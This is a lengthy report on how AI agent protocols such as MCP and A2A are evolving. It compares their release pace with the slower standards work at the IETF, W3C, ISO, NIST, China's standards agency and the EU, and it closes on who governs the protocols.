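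METR updated its measurements in November 2026, after adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

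The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a consistent error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The uncertainty for a single model can also be very large. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

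Each doubling of AI time horizons may not be an equal advance either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

New models come out more often than new protocol versions. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In the 245 days between the last two MCP versions, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, all of which could call tools using the existing version of MCP.

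Longer tasks do eventually require changes to a protocol. MCP's tool calls worked well when the answer came back quickly, but an agent might now start a job that runs for hours, and the connection could time out before the job finished. The maintainers therefore added Tasks, which gives the client an identifier so that it can check on the job and collect the result when it is ready. Developers' experience with the first design led to a new one within eight months, and the maintainers still want to develop it further before making it part of the core protocol. If a standards body had standardised the first design in 2025, its users would soon have replaced it.

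### How many versions fit into one standard?

Dividing the time a standard takes by the gap between MCP versions gives a rough measure of the mismatch:

| Gap between MCP versions | Versions in three years | Versions in 1,170 days |
|---|---|---|
| 157.5 days (mean so far) | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| 245 days (latest) | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| About 182 days (planned after March 2027) | 6.0 | 6.4 |

A working group that based its first draft on the current version of MCP could therefore expect four to seven newer versions before it published. But this count treats minor changes, such as a new kind of default value in a form, the same as major ones, such as the removal of sessions. MCP has made two major changes to the way remote clients and servers connect, in March 2025 and July 2026, 489 days apart. At that rate, only two or three such changes would happen while an RFC was in progress. This estimate is weak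 because it relies on a single interval, but it comes closer to counting the changes that would force a standards group to start again.

The seven-to-one ratio also compares the time between a project's releases with the time the IETF takes to move a proposal to publication. A project that publishes every five months may take longer than that to turn an idea into a published change. Removing sessions took about 13 months, roughly a third of the IETF's median, which is a much smaller advantage than seven to one. This comparison is also imperfect because most RFCs cover more than one change, though even a short RFC can take over three years.

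MCP's new release schedule also adds some delay. The maintainers must have accepted and finished a proposal two and a half months before the release that includes it, according to Model Context Protocol. A proposal that just misses that date waits eight and a half months for the next release. The project accepts this delay to give library authors time to prepare, and the wait is still far shorter than for an RFC.

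Future versions may break less existing code. When the maintainers announced the July 2026 version, they expected that developers who adopted it could move to later versions without rewriting the code that manages connections. Their November roadmap makes that seem optimistic for servers on the user's own computer, which may have to switch to the web-style messages that remote servers use. The roadmap also includes a redesign of the format for tool results, because the current one allows the same result in two forms and developers have handled them differently.

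### What changes slowly

MCP and A2A have changed most in the parts their own developers invented: sessions, task states, message labels and the format of results. Both protocols are built on much older standards. In June 2025, MCP began to require a method the IETF had published in 2020 for tying an access token to one server. The July 2026 version added a check, taken from a 2022 RFC, of which service had authorised the user. A2A Project's *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* lists the IETF's 2015 standard for digital signatures among those the protocol adopted. TLS 1.3, another of these older standards, dates from 2018.

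None of these standards had to keep pace with improvements in agents. A signature proves who published an Agent Card, whether the agent can work for five minutes or five hours. A standards body could spend three years on such a building block and still produce something useful, as long as it left the names of operations and the format of results to the protocols built on top of it.

However, the way MCP uses these standards has changed often. The June 2025 and July 2026 versions both altered the rules for authorisation, which takes up most of developers' integration time, according to Model Context Protocol. The July version also deprecated one method of registering clients with a server and recommended another. A developer could therefore rely on a stable IETF standard and still have to rewrite the code that connects it to MCP.

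Agents also create needs that the older standards did not fully cover. MCP's authorisation rules are designed for a person who is present and can approve access in a browser. Increasingly, according to the November roadmap, the caller is an agent running in a data centre for a user who is away, and it may hand part of the job to another agent that should have less authority. Many servers handle this with keys that users paste in or with long-lived tokens, and anyone who steals one may be able to act as the user. The maintainers intend to build a replacement largely from existing standards, in coordination with two IETF working groups. Model Context Protocol (2026) had already said in August that it wanted to help those groups develop what agents need. A three-year wait would do more harm for authorisation than for message formats, because companies are already giving agents access and will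 keep using pasted keys until they have something better.

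## What has the IETF done about agents?

MCP and A2A already rely on older IETF standards, and several IETF working groups are adapting those standards for agents. The IETF has been slower to start on a protocol specifically for agents. In July 2026, a year after their first side meeting on the subject, participants were still arguing about what a working group should do.

### From side meetings to formal proposals

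Side meetings are informal sessions held during an IETF week, and they cannot make decisions. *AI Protocols* (Jennings, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists two in 2025, in Madrid and Montreal. The Montreal meeting drew 125 people in person and about as many online, according to the IETF post on agent communications. Jim Mozley was also scheduled to present drafts in Montreal on how agents could find one another (IETF, 2025).

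A BoF called CATALIST followed in Shenzhen on 18 March 2026. Its organisers did not want to form a working group. The Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* describes a session to survey agent work inside and outside the IETF and identify what the IETF could take on. Jennings and colleagues used the session to announce that they expected to propose a working group in July.

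Their plan changed a good deal. In January, Dave Raggett of W3C summarised a draft charter that included a new protocol for agents to work together, probably with A2A as its starting point. By July the group, now called agentproto, had dropped that protocol and planned instead to write a session protocol that MCP and A2A could run on top of, a framework for combining it with other standards, and some background documents. This avoided a direct contest with A2A, but the session protocol would matter only if MCP, A2A or something similar adopted it.

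Suresh Krishnan filed the request for a BoF on 17 May, and the IETF approved it on 11 June, according to the history in the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols* (2026). Krishnan's request, also titled *Agent Communication Protocols* (2026), lists nine proponents. Several worked for companies that build or run networks, including Cisco, Huawei, Nokia and China Mobile. None gave an Anthropic or Google address.

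By November there were four main efforts:

| Effort | Subject | BoF | Status on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATALIST | Coordinating agent work | 18 March 2026 | Did not seek a working group |
| DAWN | Finding agents | 21 July 2026 | Scope disputed, no charter decision in the minutes |
| agentproto | Sessions and a framework | 23 July 2026 | Charter open for revision after the BoF |
| AUDIT | Tracing what agents did | On the agenda for November 2026 | Charter proposed |

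### What the July votes show

The agentproto BoF in Vienna lasted two hours, and the IETF attendance list has 368 names. At the end, the chairs asked for a show of hands on eight questions. The results are in IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), a draft that one of the chairs compiled with an AI agent from the note-takers' records:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
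|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a group form, with a charter based on this draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
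| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Excluding those with no opinion, three-quarters wanted a group and about the same proportion rejected its scope. If everyone who answered the scope question also answered the one on forming a group, at least 68 people wanted a group but thought the scope was wrong.

The vote on scope doesn't show what those who voted no wanted instead. Some speakers asked for a smaller charter, while others wanted to add subjects such as revoking an agent's access. Laurent Ciavaglia, a proponent from Nokia, also warned against confusing "is it correct" with "is it complete". Someone who thought the draft left out one important item could reasonably have voted no.

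The 42 potential implementers are harder to interpret because they were individuals expressing willingness, and the count does not show whether any of them worked on a widely used agent. A protocol that connects different companies' agents needs the large companies to adopt it. Forty-two actual implementations would be plenty, since TLS 1.3 had 21 in Huitema's sample. The chairs added the question during the session, and only 110 people answered it, compared with 194 for the previous question.

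None of the votes was binding. The chairs still had to confirm the results on the mailing list, and the steering group decides whether to charter a group. *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability* (Hayes, 2026) reported that the IETF had chartered agentproto, but that cannot be right, because the same article says participants still had to rewrite the charter before the steering group could review it. In November, the IETF agenda for the AUDIT session listed agentproto as related work, next to four established working groups. This suggests that work on agentproto was continuing, but it is not evidence that the group had been chartered.

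### The dispute over a session layer

The proponents' slides, IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026), use a business trip as their main example. In the Barcelona case, the traveller might tell the assistant by voice to cancel the hotel but keep the flight. By then the assistant may have handed the hotel booking to another company's agent, which has handed the payment to a third. All three have to work out which booking the traveller means, whether anyone has paid and whether a refund is due.

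The proponents argued that existing protocols handle this badly. HTTP, the web's main protocol, treats each request separately. WebSocket keeps a connection open but cannot prioritize one stream of data over another, or close part of a conversation and leave the rest running. Media over QUIC, a newer IETF protocol for live media, looked promising to them but does not define agents.

The proponents wanted a layer between MCP or A2A above and the protocols that carry the data below. It would open, update and end sessions among several agents and tools, and let a participant rejoin after a crash. It would carry voice, chat and bulk data together, so that a cancellation could interrupt a large file transfer. It would also maintain *context*, the information that links each message and booking to its task. MCP, A2A and other frameworks each maintained context in their own way, and the proponents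 feared that agents built on different frameworks would not work together. Suhas Nandakumar, speaking as an implementer, described dozens of agent frameworks that developers had to connect with custom code.

Aijun Wang asked what was missing from existing protocols. Ciavaglia replied that work so far had identified gaps and precise requirements. But the draft charter had the group writing a gap analysis in parallel with the session protocol, so it could have been designing a solution while still working out which problems needed one. Ted Hardie suggested writing the framework first.

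Other critics thought the problem belonged in applications. Mark Nottingham asked why it was better to build context into the protocol than to let the programs at each end manage it. Richard Barnes pointed out that the protocols for web pages, email and remote login have no way to pause and resume, and asked for an example of such a session layer in a less changeable setting. The closest precedent anyone raised was SIP, which sets up internet phone calls. But Hardie noted that SIP manages context mostly at the start of a call. The proponents wanted a protocol that could add and remove participants throughout.

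Santosh Pallagatti asked why the MCP and A2A communities would rebuild their protocols on a new IETF layer when both already handled sessions and context at scale. Parisa Foroughi added that A2A already has a context identifier, which agents working towards the same goal can share. This is the most serious objection, because a session layer that neither community used would do little for interoperability. The proponents had some evidence of interest, as Dapeng Liu of Alibaba said that someone from MCP had submitted a change to the draft charter. That shows a willingness to cooperate, but not an agreement to adopt the result.

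Participants also drew opposite conclusions from the difficulty of securing such a system. Stephen Farrell worried that the authorisation information passing between agents would be very complicated, and that nobody had shown how to handle it safely. He suggested letting others build a proof of concept and then deciding which gaps to fill. Cullen Jennings agreed that some uses might not be possible with reasonable security today, but saw the IETF's rigour on security and privacy as a reason to do the work there. Farrell's approach lowers the risk of standardising something unsafe, but it leaves the first designs to companies, which may ship them without waiting for the IETF to review them.

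During the discussion, Hardie suggested dropping the idea of a session layer and writing a narrower protocol for passing context between organisations. Brian Trammell wanted the smallest useful set of parts, perhaps an identifier that travels with a job and some basic rules for passing it on. The hotel and payment agents would then receive the same identifier, and the traveller's cancellation could refer to it. Trammell thought the group could define the identifier's meaning in a way that fitted into A2A. Jonathan Rosenberg, another proponent, said Hardie's framing helped, but he still had in mind a larger protocol that could also add audio or video and pause a task. The smaller version would require much less of existing users, and it looks more likely to succeed.

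### Five days before MCP dropped sessions

The BoF took place on 23 July, and MCP's final specification removed protocol-level sessions on 28 July. Maxwell Gerber raised the coming change in the meeting's chat and asked how a new session layer would work with a protocol that no longer had sessions. Thomas McCarthy-Howe replied that it made no difference because theirs was a different layer.

That reply is largely right. An MCP session linked one client to one server, whereas the proposed sessions would connect several parties, possibly for hours and across different media. Removing MCP sessions does not remove the need for these, and Gerber later wondered whether he had read too much into the word "session".

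Even so, the change weakened part of the proponents' case. Their slides cited MCP's session handling as a reason for a common layer, but their description of it was out of date within a week. Rosenberg argued that the difficulty of supporting MCP sessions in large deployments showed that a new protocol was needed. But MCP's maintainers solved the problem by dropping sessions and passing identifiers in ordinary requests, which also supports the critics who wanted applications to manage context.

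The news should not have surprised anyone at the BoF, because developers had been able to test the new version since about the time Krishnan filed the request. A standards group can follow work like this by watching vendors' plans as well as their published specifications.

A2A would have caused more trouble. If the IETF had immediately adopted the January plan and started from that month's A2A, version 1.0 would have changed almost every message in the IETF's starting text by March. The July charter has a milder form of this problem because its gap analysis would examine existing open-source protocols, which keep changing.

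Drafts that build on MCP are exposed to the same changes. The IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* lists 12 related documents, including a proposal for carrying MCP over Media over QUIC. One version of the proposal appeared on 2 March 2026 and another on 6 July, about three weeks before MCP's final specification.

### Finding agents

The BoF for DAWN (Discovery of Agents, Workloads and Named entities) took place two days before agentproto's. An assistant that already knows a hotel chain's web domain can fetch the chain's Agent Card. DAWN was meant for cases where the assistant has to find a suitable agent first, but participants disagreed about how widely it should search.

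One example discussed in the minutes from IETF (2026) was an agent asking who on the internet can translate French into English. Eric Rescorla considered discovery on that scale implausible, and Rosenberg called it unsolvable. Both distinguished it from finding an agent inside one organisation, which Rosenberg thought existing directory systems could largely handle. Benjamin Schwartz compared the useful part to asking whether anyone nearby can print a PDF, a problem that older standards may already have solved. These comments raised doubts about whether DAWN could solve the internet-wide problem and whether the smaller one needed a new group.

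Jari Arkko proposed a middle course in which an agent would query a directory run by a party it already knew and trusted. The directory would store each agent's record in a common format. Hardie wanted to start with what companies already publish and people already use, then make those systems work together.

DAWN's draft scope left out trust. Muhammad Usama Sardar thought this made little sense for internet-wide discovery, because some of the agents found could be malicious. A directory that lists a fake hotel agent next to the real one would help the attacker. Leaving trust out would make DAWN easier to finish, but users would need another system to tell the two agents apart.

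Éric Vyncke, the responsible area director, said that if the discussion was far enough along by September, the IETF's leadership could consider a charter in October and the group could be ready for the November meeting. If participants were still disagreeing about everything, it would not be ready even by March 2027. *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support* (Hayes, 2026) reported that the IETF had declined to charter DAWN, but the minutes contain no such decision. Vyncke closed the session unsure whether a charter would follow, though "way more positive now".

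### Tracing what agents did

In May, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) asked the IETF for a birds-of-a-feather (BoF) session on how to trace a mistake when an agent's task involves several companies. If a hotel agent books the wrong week, for example, the assistant's maker, the hotel chain and the payment company each hold part of the answer. The problem grows as agents act for people across several services.

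Under the proposed charter excerpted in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026), the group would add audit information to existing protocols, such as HTTP and OAuth, and write guidance on running audits securely and protecting privacy. AUDIT therefore depends less than agentproto on persuading people to adopt something new.

The IETF put the BoF on the agenda for its San Francisco meeting of 14 to 20 November. Speakers were due to present use cases from individual users, companies managing cloud services, and audio and text conversations. The session also had time set aside to ask whether participants supported a working group, but as with agentproto, a favourable answer would not create one.

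At the agentproto BoF, Naveed Ihsanullah had raised a problem that AUDIT will also face. Sessions end and credentials expire, so auditors looking months later may find a record of the agent but be unable to tell who was responsible for it. He asked which group would define a lasting owner, since the identity work covers only the credentials that agents use while running.

### Groups already at work

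Some of the IETF's existing groups have narrower jobs. One of them, AIPREF (AI Preferences), is developing a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content, such as whether developers may train models on it. Publishers could put these preferences in HTTP headers or in `robots.txt`, the file that gives a website's instructions to automated visitors. Flanagan (2026) explains in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* that AIPREF does not try to enforce these preferences, check whether anyone followed them or verify who is visiting.

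The Web Bot Auth group is developing a cryptographic way for automated visitors to prove their identity to websites. An airline could then admit the traveller's assistant and refuse a program that merely uses the assistant's name. The group was already meeting in November 2025, according to an agenda from IETF (2025), while the agentproto proponents were still holding side meetings. Its narrow task may have helped it start sooner.

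WIMSE works on identity for *workloads*, or running programs, and the agentproto charter would leave WIMSE to define separate identities for agents. With its own identity, an assistant could have fewer permissions than the traveller, and the traveller could revoke its access without affecting anything else. The hotel could also distinguish the assistant's actions from the traveller's.

The charter would leave permissions to the OAuth group. MCP and A2A already use OAuth, but Kathleen Moriarty told the agentproto BoF that people had found it a poor fit for agents and had proposed alternatives. One of these, Dick Hardt's AAuth, groups many interactions under a "mission", such as arranging the Barcelona trip. Hardie warned against confusing a token that links a request to a mission with one that authorises an action. If a system confused the two, a restaurant agent that needed only the trip's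 dates might also be able to charge the traveller's card.

This division of labour avoids duplication, but it means agentproto would not control its own pace. If its framework needed a change to OAuth or WIMSE, agentproto would have to present the requirement to that group and wait for a decision.

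## What have W3C, ISO and public agencies done about agents?

In May 2026, China's national standards agency published seven documents on how agents connect, about ten months after the work publicly launched. W3C, ISO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) have nothing comparable. W3C hosts two drafts that are not on its standards track, and ISO's committee on AI has no project with agents in its title. The US government has started by asking for comments. In Europe, standards for AI in general ran so late that lawmakers postponed the rules that relied on them.

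### W3C's two drafts

Anyone can propose or join a W3C community group without being a W3C member. The group can publish a specification, but it is not a W3C standard. It does not go through the reviews and implementation tests required for a Recommendation, and hosting the work does not mean that W3C endorses it.

The community group closest to A2A began with a proposal from Gaowei Chang on 8 May 2025. W3C's *AI Agent Protocol Community Group* lists among its aims ways for agents to find one another, prove their identity, describe their abilities and agree who does what. W3C (2025) announced the group's first draft, a white paper on an "Agent Network Protocol", 15 days after the proposal, so much of the text probably existed already. A draft protocol and a set of use cases followed on 19 August. The group was still active in October 2026, when its mailing list received 132 messages, up from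 four in June.

In October, Flanagan compared AI work at W3C and the IETF and found less direct duplication than readers might expect. This group is a partial exception, because DAWN, WIMSE and agentproto at the IETF also cover discovery, identity and communication.

WebMCP has more commercial support, with editors from Microsoft and Google. It is a browser interface through which a web page can offer functions to an agent, not a version of MCP. An airline could register a flight search on its booking page, and a traveller's assistant would call it directly instead of reading the page and clicking buttons. The draft, *WebMCP*, comes from W3C's Web Machine Learning Community Group and carries a notice that it is not on the standards track, although Brosset (2026) places the work in W3C's Web Machine Learning Working Group.

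The WebMCP draft reached users' browsers quickly. Editors volunteered on 22 January 2026, and the group had a specification draft by 5 February. Google's Chrome team launched an early preview five days later. In May, W3C (2026) recorded the group's plan to seek an early review from W3C's security, privacy and accessibility specialists and its Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which examines how new proposals fit the web as a whole. TAG met members of the WebMCP group on 5 August, almost six months after the preview, but had not delivered its response by 20 August, according to W3C (2026).

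TAG members disagreed about how to respond to the proposal. In the discussion published as W3C TAG's *Incubation*, one member, Marcos, called it "very bad" and said that WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari, was strongly against it. Another, Ehsan, expected people to exploit it but thought TAG should steer it because it would probably go ahead anyway. Ehsan's approach may secure some privacy protections, but TAG would give up the chance to stop a design it thinks is unsafe.

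WebKit's opposition also makes it harder for WebMCP to become a W3C Recommendation. W3C usually wants two independent implementations first, and Chrome and Microsoft's Edge share an engine. If WebKit stays out, the obvious candidate for a second implementation is Firefox. Google and Microsoft could still ship WebMCP without a Recommendation, and websites might adopt it because so many people use Chrome and Edge. The W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group urged people to comment before "implementation momentum makes the current design effectively permanent". That point is still a long way off, because WebMCP is in early preview and Google can change it without breaking many websites.

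### ISO's management standards

ISO and the IEC handle AI through a joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. By September 2025, it had published 40 documents and had 61 active projects, with more than 800 experts taking part, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). Agents appear in the plan only as future work. The group responsible for data planned to start work on managing agents' context within 12 months. Another group hoped to identify "potential projects" on AI agents within 36 months, or by about September 2028. A third listed artificial general intelligence as a possible topic in five years or more.

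As of June 2026, none of the projects ISO listed had "agent" in its title, though several could still apply to agents. A standard on logging what an AI system does and guidance on human oversight had both reached the final approval stage, and a project on reporting AI incidents had just begun. ISO/IEC JTC 1, the committee above SC 42, met in May 2026, and its highlights include groups on the metaverse and on computers modelled on the brain, but none on agents (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026).

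SC 42 is also revising its vocabulary. ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms, dates from July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. National bodies have voted on an amendment covering generative AI, and iTeh's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025) gives 17 March 2027 for publication of the European version. Work on a second amendment began on 26 October 2025, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*. Potter, who follows the committee for archivists, links the current revisions to the meaning of "agentic AI". A shared definition would help people who write later standards and laws, but developers have built thousands of agents without one.

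The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI systems, decide who is responsible for them, check whether its controls work and fix any that don't. An outside auditor can then certify the organisation. A protocol, by contrast, applies to programs, and a developer can test whether a program follows it. If the hotel chain in the Barcelona example had a 42001 certificate, the traveller would know that it had a process for managing AI risks, but not whether the hotel's agent checks who is calling before it cancels a booking.

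Management standards are less likely than technical ones to become obsolete when technology changes quickly. MCP's removal of sessions in July 2026 forced some developers to rewrite their servers, but it did not make any of ISO/IEC 42001 obsolete. The standard still took years to write. SC 42 set up an advisory group on the subject in October 2019 and approved the project a year later, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), and ISO published the standard in December 2023. Guidance on how to implement it was still at an early stage in 2026.

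A company could use ISO/IEC 42001 to catch an unsafe default in MCP or A2A, for example by making its security team review every new connection. But each company would have to find the problem for itself, whereas a safer protocol would fix it for all of them.

### The US consultations

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and technical guidance. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) summarises the initiative's three parts: helping industry develop agent standards and promoting US leadership in international bodies; supporting community-run open-source protocols; and funding or conducting research on agent security and identity.

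NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes a modest role for the agency, hosting technical meetings and analysing gaps. NIST does not plan to write a rival to MCP or A2A, both of which would fit its description of protocols worth supporting. The initiative also has a national aim, "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

The first documents were requests for information. Pillsbury, a law firm, lists three deadlines in 2026:

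- 9 March for comments on how to secure AI agent systems
- 20 March for submissions to listening sessions on what holds back the adoption of AI, including in finance
- 2 April for comments on a concept paper about agent identity

The identity paper deals with the same gap as the IETF's WIMSE and OAuth groups. None of the three documents sets a requirement, and NIST did not announce a date for a finished standard when it launched the initiative. CAISI's acting director, Austin Mayron, explained at a conference summarised in Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus Opportunities Risks and Governance* (2026) that the initiative's output will be voluntary. Pillsbury still advised banks and other institutions to respond early because the results might later influence government purchasing and financial supervision.

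### China's seven documents

China has gone furthest. Its GB/Z 185-2026 series covers most of what MCP and A2A do and some of what the IETF is still debating. The seven parts deal with overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, agent description, discovery, interaction between agents and tool use. PlusStd's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for the part on identity codes, dates that part to 22 May 2026. Officials presented the whole series at a press conference on 26 June. According to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, the series introduces a domestic protocol, the Agent Interconnection Protocols, partly because there was no international agreement on how to manage agents' identities.

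The industry ministry's explanation, 工信微报's *AI进入“协同时代”！* (2026), argues that neither MCP nor A2A has produced a consensus or fully meets the industry's needs. Under the Chinese series, a registration service verifies each agent, opens an account for it and issues a unique identity code and credentials. Two agents must authenticate each other before they interact. A2A, by comparison, accepts an unsigned Agent Card. If the traveller's assistant and the hotel's agent both followed the Chinese series, a fake hotel agent would first have to get past the registration service or steal a real agent's credentials.

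The registration service can also lock an agent or cancel its registration. This helps if someone has hijacked the agent, but it gives the service's operator power over which agents can take part. An open IETF review would probably have produced objections to this, but China's process was less open to outsiders. Siemens was the only foreign company involved in the first two parts of a related series on large language models, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025).

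The process was still very fast. A state standards institute and more than 80 organisations launched a joint initiative on agent protocols at the World AI Conference in July 2025. By December, 27 organisations, including Huawei and China Telecom, had joined a pilot, according to the newspaper Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (2026). (The headline counts eight documents, but the ministry lists seven.) The standards were published in May 2026, about ten months after the launch. The IETF's median time to publish an RFC in 2020 was almost four times as long.

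The two are not equivalent, though, because "GB/Z" marks a guiding technical document, which has less weight than a voluntary national standard. Chinese committees also use the category for AI chips because that technology is immature and changing fast. SESEC's experts heard that the agent documents might become voluntary standards after the pilot, or mandatory ones "where warranted". China has in effect published early and postponed the decision on binding rules. If the pilot exposes a bad design, the agency can change it before anyone is legally required to follow it, although companies that have already built products will have to pay for the change.

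Four Chinese companies, Ant Group, Huawei, Alibaba and ZTE, are also backing *Technical Requirements for AI Agent Interoperability* at ITU-T, the standards arm of the ITU, a United Nations agency. The target date is December 2027. The work might let them bring parts of the Chinese design into an international standard. Another ITU-T group planned to discuss new AI security projects in December 2025 and to hold a workshop on digital identity, including for agents, in spring 2026.

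### How late standards delayed Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 and sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Many of the requirements are general. For instance, a high-risk system must allow effective human oversight, but the Act leaves the details of how to achieve this to standards. A company that follows a *harmonised standard*, one that the European Commission has requested and accepted, is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method, but it then has to show that the method is good enough.

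The Commission asked for these standards in May 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act. It gave CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies made up of national ones, until 30 April 2025 to deliver them. That left 15 months for the Commission to check the standards and for companies to adapt before most of the high-risk rules took effect on 2 August 2026.

The original deadline was optimistic, allowing 23 months for standards on ten subjects when ISO/IEC 42001 alone had taken over three years from project approval to publication. The committee responsible, JTC 21, missed it. Smith, who has edited ISO documents on AI, expected the standards no earlier than 2026 because the subject was complex, the standards bodies had few resources and the timetable was already tight. Smith added that JTC 21 was one of the largest and most diverse European committees in memory, so reaching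 consensus meant consulting many people. Parts of the Act also had no counterpart in existing international work, so the committee could not simply adopt ISO's texts.

ISO/IEC 42001 mainly helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, while the EU AI Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights. A company could manage its own risks well and still leave a rejected job applicant with no protection.

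On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The rules would apply once standards and other support were available, or by set final dates if they were not. Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, preferred fixed dates. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the vote on 16 June 2026 as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The change took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

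Stand-alone high-risk AI systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months later than the Act first required. High-risk AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028, a delay of one year.

Agent Liability EU lists two causes of the delay besides late standards: the EU's AI Office had been slow to publish guidance, and member states did not have enough organisations ready to assess high-risk systems. The package was also part of a wider effort to simplify rules for business, which might have produced some delay even if JTC 21 had finished on time. But Parliament and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* also cite the need for standards, and it is hard to see how lawmakers could have justified so long a delay without that reason.

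The new dates are binding on companies but not on JTC 21. While negotiations were still under way, DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* advised companies to follow the development of EN 18286, a standard on quality management for AI providers. Companies that use such a standard gain the presumption of compliance only after CEN and CENELEC publish it and the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal. If the remaining standards are delayed far into 2027, companies will again have little time to use them.

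Even if they had been on time, these standards would have done little for agent protocols. The ten subjects are risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and methods for checking compliance. None is specific to agents, and neither MCP nor A2A existed when the Commission drew up the list. The standards will apply to an agent if its use is high-risk, so the maker of an agent that screens job applicants will need to keep logs and protect it from attack. The traveller's assistant would almost certainly fall outside the high-risk rules. JTC 21 has also taken up the second amendment to ISO's AI vocabulary. Europe may therefore eventually share ISO's definition of an agent, but it has not asked for a standard way for two agents to authenticate each other.

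This is where the main projects stand:

| Body | Item | Start | Status | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W3C community group | AI Agent Protocol | May 2025 | Drafts outside the standards track | None given |
| W3C community group | WebMCP | Specification draft by February 2026 | Draft outside the standards track, awaiting TAG's response in August 2026 | None given |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | Possible projects on AI agents | In the September 2025 plan | No agent title in the June 2026 project list | Proposals by about September 2028 |
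| ISO/IEC SC 42 | Second amendment to AI vocabulary | October 2025 | Early drafting | None given |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | ISO/IEC 42001, for organisations | October 2020 | Standard | Published December 2023 |
| NIST | AI Agent Standards Initiative | February 2026 | First comment periods closed by April 2026 | None given at launch |
| ITU-T | Requirements for agent interoperability | In the 2025–2028 programme | Under study | December 2027 |
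| China's standards agency | GB/Z 185-2026, agent interconnection | July 2025 | Guidance, which may become a standard | Published May 2026 |
| CEN and CENELEC | Standards for the AI Act | May 2023 | Late | Originally April 2025; high-risk rules now start in December 2027 |

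## Who decides what goes into MCP and A2A?

Anthropic and Google have handed their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects such as Kubernetes. This changed who pays for the projects' events and who manages their names, but had much less effect on who writes the specifications. Eight people vote on changes to MCP, and the group's two leaders, both Anthropic employees, can veto the result. A2A has a committee of company representatives.

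### From company project to foundation

Google was the first to give its protocol away. It launched A2A in April 2025 and donated it on 23 June, when the Linux Foundation (2025) set up a separate A2A project. Google expected neutral governance to keep the protocol independent of any vendor and to speed up its adoption.

Anthropic kept MCP for just over a year before donating it to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, on 9 December 2025. Anthropic co-founded the fund with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Model Context Protocol (2025) told developers that little would change, because the same maintainers would keep making the decisions.

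A2A did not join the Agentic AI Foundation until 17 August 2026, when the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) announced it as a hosted project alongside MCP. By then the foundation had more than 250 members, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). Axios reported that it had started with fewer than 40, but the Agentic AI Foundation's launch announcement (2025) names 49.

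The foundation's governing board decides how to spend the budget, which members to recruit and which projects to admit. It has no control over MCP's technical direction. The foundation does not own the specification, because contributors keep the copyright in their work and license it to everyone under the Apache 2.0 licence. A related company, LF Projects, sets the trademark policy and must approve any change to MCP's governance rules. Neither Anthropic nor the foundation could withdraw the versions already published, and unhappy developers could copy the specification and continue it under another name.

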